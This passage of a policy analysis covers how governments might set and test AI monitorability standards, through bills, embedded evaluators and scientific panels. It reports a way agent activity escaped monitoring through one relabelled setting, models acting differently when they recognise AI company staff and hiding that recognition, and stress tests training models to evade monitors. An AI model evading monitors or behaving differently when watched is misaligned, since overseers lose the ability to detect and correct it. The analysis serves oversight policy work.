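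The draft's standard of proof is a bigger problem, especially for monitorability. A low monitorability score shows that overseers might not notice harm, not that harm is imminent, so the government could not have restricted model B based on its test results. Poor monitorability would also leave officials with less evidence of what a model was trying to do, so if two models were equally dangerous, the one that was harder to monitor would be harder to block.

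Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the draft, saying the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Clearer wording on state laws would not by itself resolve the complaints about licensing evaluators or the difficulty of blocking a model.

#### A competitor's warning

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argues in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that a few dominant companies shouldn't write the rules for everyone else. He compares proposals for approved evaluators with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies and published no criteria for others to qualify. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial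 crisis.

Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, and Cohere's safety policy scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But the danger he describes, that a few evaluators will be protected from competition, is real. It differs somewhat from Bullock's fear that there will be too many undemanding evaluators. A regulator could reduce both risks by publishing the conditions for a licence, assigning an evaluator to each developer and paying for the work from a levy on the whole industry.

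### What Congress is considering

Only Congress can give an agency clear legal authority to hold back a model that fails a monitorability test. But Congress is badly suited to writing the test itself, because a catch rate fixed in law could be out of date within a year. It could instead pass a statute that lists monitorability as a property to assess, names the body that sets the threshold, and requires that body to review the threshold regularly.

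Proposals multiplied after the summer's incidents. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate. They asked mainly for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and independent audits that developers can't refuse. In October, the campaign group also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. These disclosures would be useful background for a monitorability rule, because overseers especially need to understand an AI system that helps to build its successor.

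A more detailed plan appeared in November under the title *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The news site The Washington Sun hosts a copy, but the document names no author or issuing organisation. It is a statement of policy, not a bill. It has three main parts:

- **A hazard scale.** NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define levels of danger and the safeguards that each level requires. They would publish the scale within six months, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
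- **Resident examiners.** A team of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models. The examiners would deal only with national security, and not with content moderation or business decisions.
- **Rules for military AI.** Models for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

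The hazard scale would suit monitorability well. The Energy Department grades nuclear facilities by how dangerous they are, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does much the same for laboratories that handle pathogens. An AI scale could likewise require nothing for a recipe chatbot and a very high catch rate for an agent that could sabotage a power grid. But the framework leaves the choice of safeguards to the agencies, so they might not include monitorability. Many agencies would write the scale together, with nobody designated to settle disagreements, so six months looks optimistic. The framework also doesn't specify who, if anyone, could stop a release.

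#### The newest bills

By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, following the outline they had announced on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the earlier plans.

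| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, by putting the danger threshold in the law | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, national laboratories and several agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not specified |
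| Revised FRONTIER Act | Nobody, as it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

Sexton's second option for organising the vetting is for the government to license independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that check developers' safety claims. Sexton thinks these auditors might resist political pressure better than an agency but could approve models without proper scrutiny, because the developers pay them. Sexton also points out that the original FRONTIER Act would require an auditor to report an imminent catastrophic risk but would not require anyone to decide before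 launch whether the model should go ahead. The MONITOR Act would close this gap by requiring approval for every advanced model.

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe mentions monitorability, despite the MONITOR Act's name. The closest is in the SAFE AI Act draft, which would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a way to limit fully automated AI research. It could also support a monitorability threshold, since people can hardly oversee an agent meaningfully if they can't tell what it is doing. But a developer might argue that having a person approve important actions is enough, so Congress should name monitorability if it wants CAISI to require it.

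Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, rate this draft the strongest of the three. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If OpenAI keeps up its summer pace, it could release nine more flagship models in that time. Developers already have many monitorability results, so Congress could make a simple duty to publish them take effect much sooner.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, and could add monitorability when they do.

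#### One federal test, or many state ones?

Earlier proposals would have overridden more state law than the three newest bills, none of which overrides stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

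Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded that this would be a mistake. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), Cato argues that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

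The argument against a patchwork of state rules is strong for the monitorability test, because results from California and New York would not be comparable if each state used its own test. The argument is weaker for the threshold, because if both states used a single federal test, California could require a 95% catch rate and New York 90% without making developers test twice.

### Hearing an appeal

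A developer that fails a monitorability test could have two different kinds of complaint. It might argue that the testers made a technical mistake, such as counting honest runs as misconduct. Or it might argue that the regulator exceeded its powers or treated a rival more leniently.

Courts are well suited to the second kind of complaint because they are independent of both sides and can examine classified or commercially sensitive evidence in private. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether a monitor was suitable or whether 1,000 runs were independent. A small technical panel with the power to order a new test could settle those questions first, and a court could review its decision on legal grounds.

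The restriction would probably have to stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could release the model and make the appeal pointless. But a wrongly blocked model can lose most of its commercial value in a few months, so the panel would need a short deadline. Two weeks would often be enough to rerun a disputed test.

### Should the government set criteria at all?

Some critics reject the whole idea. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients fighting internet censorship, responded in September to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for regulation. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026), he argues that history shows the state is probably the worst possible custodian of such a powerful technology for publishing and analysing information. He notes that Anthropic can slow its own work whenever it likes, without forcing others to do the same.

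Byrne's main legal argument is that writing software is generally protected speech in the United States, unless the author intends to commit or help with a crime. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because, unlike writing software, accounting fraud is not a constitutional right. He also expects outside evaluators to behave like the groups that pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts.

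The speech argument would carry some weight in court, but probably less against a monitorability test than against rules on what a chatbot can tell people. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A test of whether a monitor can catch an agent's sabotage is also mostly about what software does. A rule dictating how a model must word its reasoning would be easier to challenge.

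His worry about pressure from evaluators is a good reason to define their task narrowly. An examiner who can report only a catch rate and a false-alarm rate has little opportunity to influence a model's political views, far less than one with a general duty to judge whether a model is "safe".

The point about voluntary restraint is weaker if the monitorability tax is large, because a developer that slows down alone could lose customers to less careful rivals without making the public safer.

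Rejecting public criteria would not keep the government out of release decisions either. After the events of June and July, Sexton described a government veto over releases as "already the status quo". Someone who shares Byrne's distrust of the state would therefore need not only to oppose new criteria but also to get Congress or the courts to take away the power that officials are already using.

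## What part should independent scientists play?

Whoever sets a monitorability threshold will need people who can judge whether the test behind it works and who have no stake in a model passing, but such people are scarce. OpenAI wrote the leading test suite, Google DeepMind researchers proposed opaque serial depth, and the developers of closed models decide who sees the raw chains of thought (CoTs). Outsiders who want to study monitorability can use open models, which tend to be less capable, or ask a developer for access. Many of these outsiders have also worked for a developer, and that experience is part of what makes them worth consulting. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the sceptic about depth limits, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

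### What makes a scientist independent?

The most familiar test of independence is financial. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter, and would also exclude organisations that have other significant business with frontier developers. That rule is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's naming the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, because Accenture announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to its clients.

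An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. August (2026), a working AI auditor, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that what outsiders learn about a system's failures generally depends on the goodwill of its builders. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may get the next model too late, or not at all. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

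That paper sorts access into three levels, and each would allow a different kind of monitorability test. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs, which is enough for staged cheating tasks if the outputs include the raw CoT. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the activations a probe needs. White-box access lets an evaluator retrain the model, which the toughest stress tests require because they train the model to evade its monitor.

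Control over publication matters as much as access. A scientist who can see everything but needs the company's consent to publish is in much the same position as a hired consultant.

Career and social ties are the hardest to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Scientific American that giving auditors desks among company staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

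Monitorability research has too few qualified people to turn away everyone with a conflict of interest, as accountancy can. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar shortage of specialists in some diseases. It can grant a waiver to an adviser with a financial conflict when it needs that person's expertise enough, and it publishes the waivers. A monitorability panel could likewise grant and publish waivers for past employment at a developer, while barring anyone who currently works for a developer or owns its shares.

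### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence first

Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that the industry needs shared technical standards for loss-of-control risk but isn't ready to write them. People first need a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what each company does about it and how well that works. Companies' public claims are too general to provide this.

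She therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about a model, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's safety methods. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, and mostly learn about each other's work from what is public.
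- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain much less than employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

The third benefit seems the most important for monitorability. If a panel announced only that a monitor was "adequate", outsiders could not tell whether it was as poor as Li and colleagues' AI jury.

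Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but didn't publish its prompts or code, and readers still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The two approaches differ less for monitorability than for loss of control in general, because a developer can make a precise claim about monitorability, such as a catch rate on a named set of tasks. An evaluator can check that claim now, but whether the tasks resemble real misconduct is an open question of the kind Cotra has in mind.

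Her argument supports starting with disclosure but doesn't justify delaying every standard, because a crude test also produces evidence. OpenAI found the flaw in its sandbagging test only after applying it to a large training run and reading the transcripts.

### What evaluators asked for

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They set five minimum conditions:

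1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and can publish their findings, methods and terms of access. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
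4. Companies don't retaliate, and evaluators have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed in November, announcing arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements, taken mainly from the evaluators' publications: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

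| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models with their raw CoTs, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in METR's October assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
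| What the evaluator can reveal about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Other terms | No company veto over publication | Nothing published about internal-only models | Nothing published from staff interviews unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

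### What they got

Anthropic's terms come closer to the letter. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

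A company can still remove a lot under such a rule, as METR's first results showed. On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

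This doesn't clearly break the letter's conditions, which allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property, but it falls well short of what Cotra wants. Redaction was a smaller problem earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that no redactions were important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

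METR has publicly disagreed with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That is some evidence against Gyges's view that METR can't be a meaningful check, though his point about authority stands, since Anthropic could ignore the finding.

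OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

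The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep important findings from the public. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and told OpenAI what it found, but it could not have published the results.

Other terms are better than the headlines suggest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This meets the demand in the letter for a direct channel to overseers. Apollo's pilot covers monitorability directly, since its team will examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developer.

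Goodfire, which studies models' internals, is a more awkward case. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that could sell itself to the company it assesses would fail most tests of financial independence.

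### What embedding can and can't find

Embedded evaluators can find problems that no monitorability score would reveal. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from the coding tool Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and removed it from monitoring, so even a model with perfectly readable reasoning could have escaped oversight.

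Evaluators on site may also see more careful reasoning than customers do. Transluce reported in August that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is using them. With AI company employees, their answers were more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible". An evaluator using a staff account could therefore overestimate how much reasoning a model writes down for ordinary customers. Evaluators could easily check this by running the same tests from an ordinary account, though a model might recognise the tests too.

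Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and mark any redaction that affects a conclusion. The developer would have to say which recommendations it will adopt. These are sensible improvements, but embedded evaluators still examine one company on terms it has agreed to, so someone else has to decide whether the test is good enough for every company.

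### How other fields use scientific committees

Governments often give that job to a standing committee of outside scientists. Three American committees and a new European one show how much the legal details matter.

| Committee | Who appoints it | Does its advice bind? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committees | The FDA | No |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No, but the Atomic Energy Act requires public reports on applications to build or run power reactors, except for classified parts |
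| Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | No, but the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important departure |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | No, but under Article 90 of the AI Act its alerts can prompt the Commission to use its powers |

The reactor committee has legal status because officials ignored one of its warnings. In June 1956, when it was only an internal adviser, it wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that there wasn't enough information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit could run without endangering the public. The Commission initially kept the letter from the public and approved construction in August. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and made its reports public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. That wasn't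 necessarily the fault the committee had feared, but Congress had already decided that hiding the advice was a mistake, without knowing whether the committee was right.

The FDA's experience with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that a public vote by advisers can expose a change in a regulator's reasoning even when it doesn't stop the decision. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisers whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds, because it reduced a brain protein associated with the disease. Three of the advisers resigned. In 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug.

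The clean air committee has the strongest legal footing of the three American bodies. In 2006 it recommended an annual limit for fine particles of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the EPA kept the limit at 15. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2009 because the EPA hadn't adequately explained it, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. So a duty to give reasons has some force if a court can enforce it.

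But the EPA also chooses the committee. In 2018 it disbanded the panel of specialists that advised the committee on particle pollution. The specialists met on their own and recommended a limit between 8 and 10, while most of the official committee, which had new members by then, supported keeping 12. The EPA kept 12. A new administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed another, and the EPA lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. The next administration dismissed that committee in January 2025.

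The European panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then choose to demand documents or evaluate the model. Under Article 91, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, so the panel doesn't have to rely on the developer to volunteer it. The panel is too new to have a record like the others'.

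For monitorability, the best combination would be the reactor committee's duty to publish, the clean air committee's right to an explanation and the European panel's route to information. None of these solves the problem of appointments, but fixed, staggered terms would help, as would a rule that officials can remove members only for misconduct. An outside body such as the National Academies could also draw up the list of candidates that officials choose from.

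### Which questions are scientific?

Independent scientists can examine whether a monitorability test detects what it is meant to detect, whether the sample is large enough and whether a hint changed the model's answer. A monitorability criterion also depends on how much risk the public should accept, which scientists can't settle, so a committee of scientists works best when its task is clear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does 10 million tasks a year and attempts sabotage in one of every 100,000. Of those 100 attempts, a monitor that catches 95% will miss 5, and one that catches 90% will miss 10. Scientists can estimate these figures and argue about the errors in them. But people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether five more missed attempts a year are acceptable in exchange for cheaper software or faster medical research, which is a political question.

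The clean air committee faced this problem in 2022. Its members agreed that the existing limit of 12 was too weak, but most favoured 8 to 10 and a minority preferred 10 to 11. Officials then had to choose the limit, which is their job. A monitorability panel could likewise describe the consequences of catch rates of 85%, 90% and 95%, and leave the choice to a regulator who answers to elected politicians.

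In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that scientists can't test. His example was the effect of very low doses of radiation, which would have taken about eight billion mice to measure directly. For now, another is whether a monitor would catch a capable model that was really trying to hide something, because researchers can't collect a sample of models known to be doing so. A panel asked this question should say plainly that it doesn't know, so that officials can't present a guess as a scientific finding.

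The panel can make the standard stricter without meaning to. Suppose it replaces some old test tasks with harder ones, and a monitor's catch rate on the same model falls from 90% to 82%. If the threshold stays at 85%, the model now fails. The panel could run the old and new tasks on the same models and publish both results, and the regulator could then decide whether to move the threshold.

### A procedure for writing the test

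A panel for monitorability could have about a dozen members, including statisticians, security specialists and people who have trained large models. It might work like this:

1. The panel publishes a draft of the test method, with the evidence for it, any dissenting opinions and each member's ties to developers. It keeps the actual tasks private.
2. Anyone can comment for three weeks. The panel replies in writing to each substantial objection.
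3. Three or four members with security clearances inspect the private tasks and any classified scenarios. They state publicly whether these follow the published method.
4. The regulator sets the threshold and gives its reasons. If it changes the panel's test, it has to explain why.
5. The panel revises the method every six months, using results from all the developers.

The cleared members could review a random sample of the private tasks instead of reading them all. If 5% of the tasks had a serious flaw, such as counting honest work as cheating, a sample of 60 would contain at least one flawed task about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The members would need more time for classified scenarios, where fewer outsiders could catch mistakes.

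Embedded evaluators would supply much of the panel's evidence but shouldn't vote on tests they wrote. Developers' scientists could answer questions and submit comments without being members. The panel would also need a rule for when to publish flaws that could help a model or an attacker evade a monitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked assessors for time to fix problems before they publish. This request is reasonable if the period is short. Security researchers often allow 90 days for ordinary software, but a developer may release its next model within that time.

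### Could a committee keep up?

Drafting, comment and revision would take about ten weeks if the panel worked quickly. A developer matching OpenAI's summer pace of one flagship model every eight weeks would release one or two before the first version was ready. After that, each version would last six months and cover about three releases. The Clean Air Act requires a review every five years, and at the same pace a developer would release more than 30 models between reviews.

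Six months is probably fast enough for the method, because the basic approach of staging misconduct and checking whether a monitor notices hasn't changed since OpenAI published its suite in December 2025. It may be too slow for the tasks. If the hardest maths problem in a government test of no-CoT capability had taken a strong student 15 minutes, about half as long as the problems Astra could manage, the test could have shown that Astra had improved but not by how much.

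The panel could prepare for this by approving a reserve of harder tasks, which testers could use as soon as a model exceeded the scale. For anything the reserve didn't cover, three members could approve an emergency change within two weeks. The change would lapse at the next regular revision unless the full panel confirmed it, so that an urgent fix didn't become permanent without public comment.

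Setting up the panel could take longer than any of this. American law generally requires a federal advisory committee to have a charter, a balanced membership and public meetings, though it can close sessions that involve classified information or trade secrets. Security clearances often take months. To have a panel by the middle of 2027, a government would need to start choosing members soon, and for the classified work it should probably favour scientists who already hold clearances.

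The panel will sometimes be late or divided. When it is, the last published version should stay in force, and releases shouldn't have to wait for the next one. Otherwise, a disagreement among members about statistics could stop a company from selling its product.
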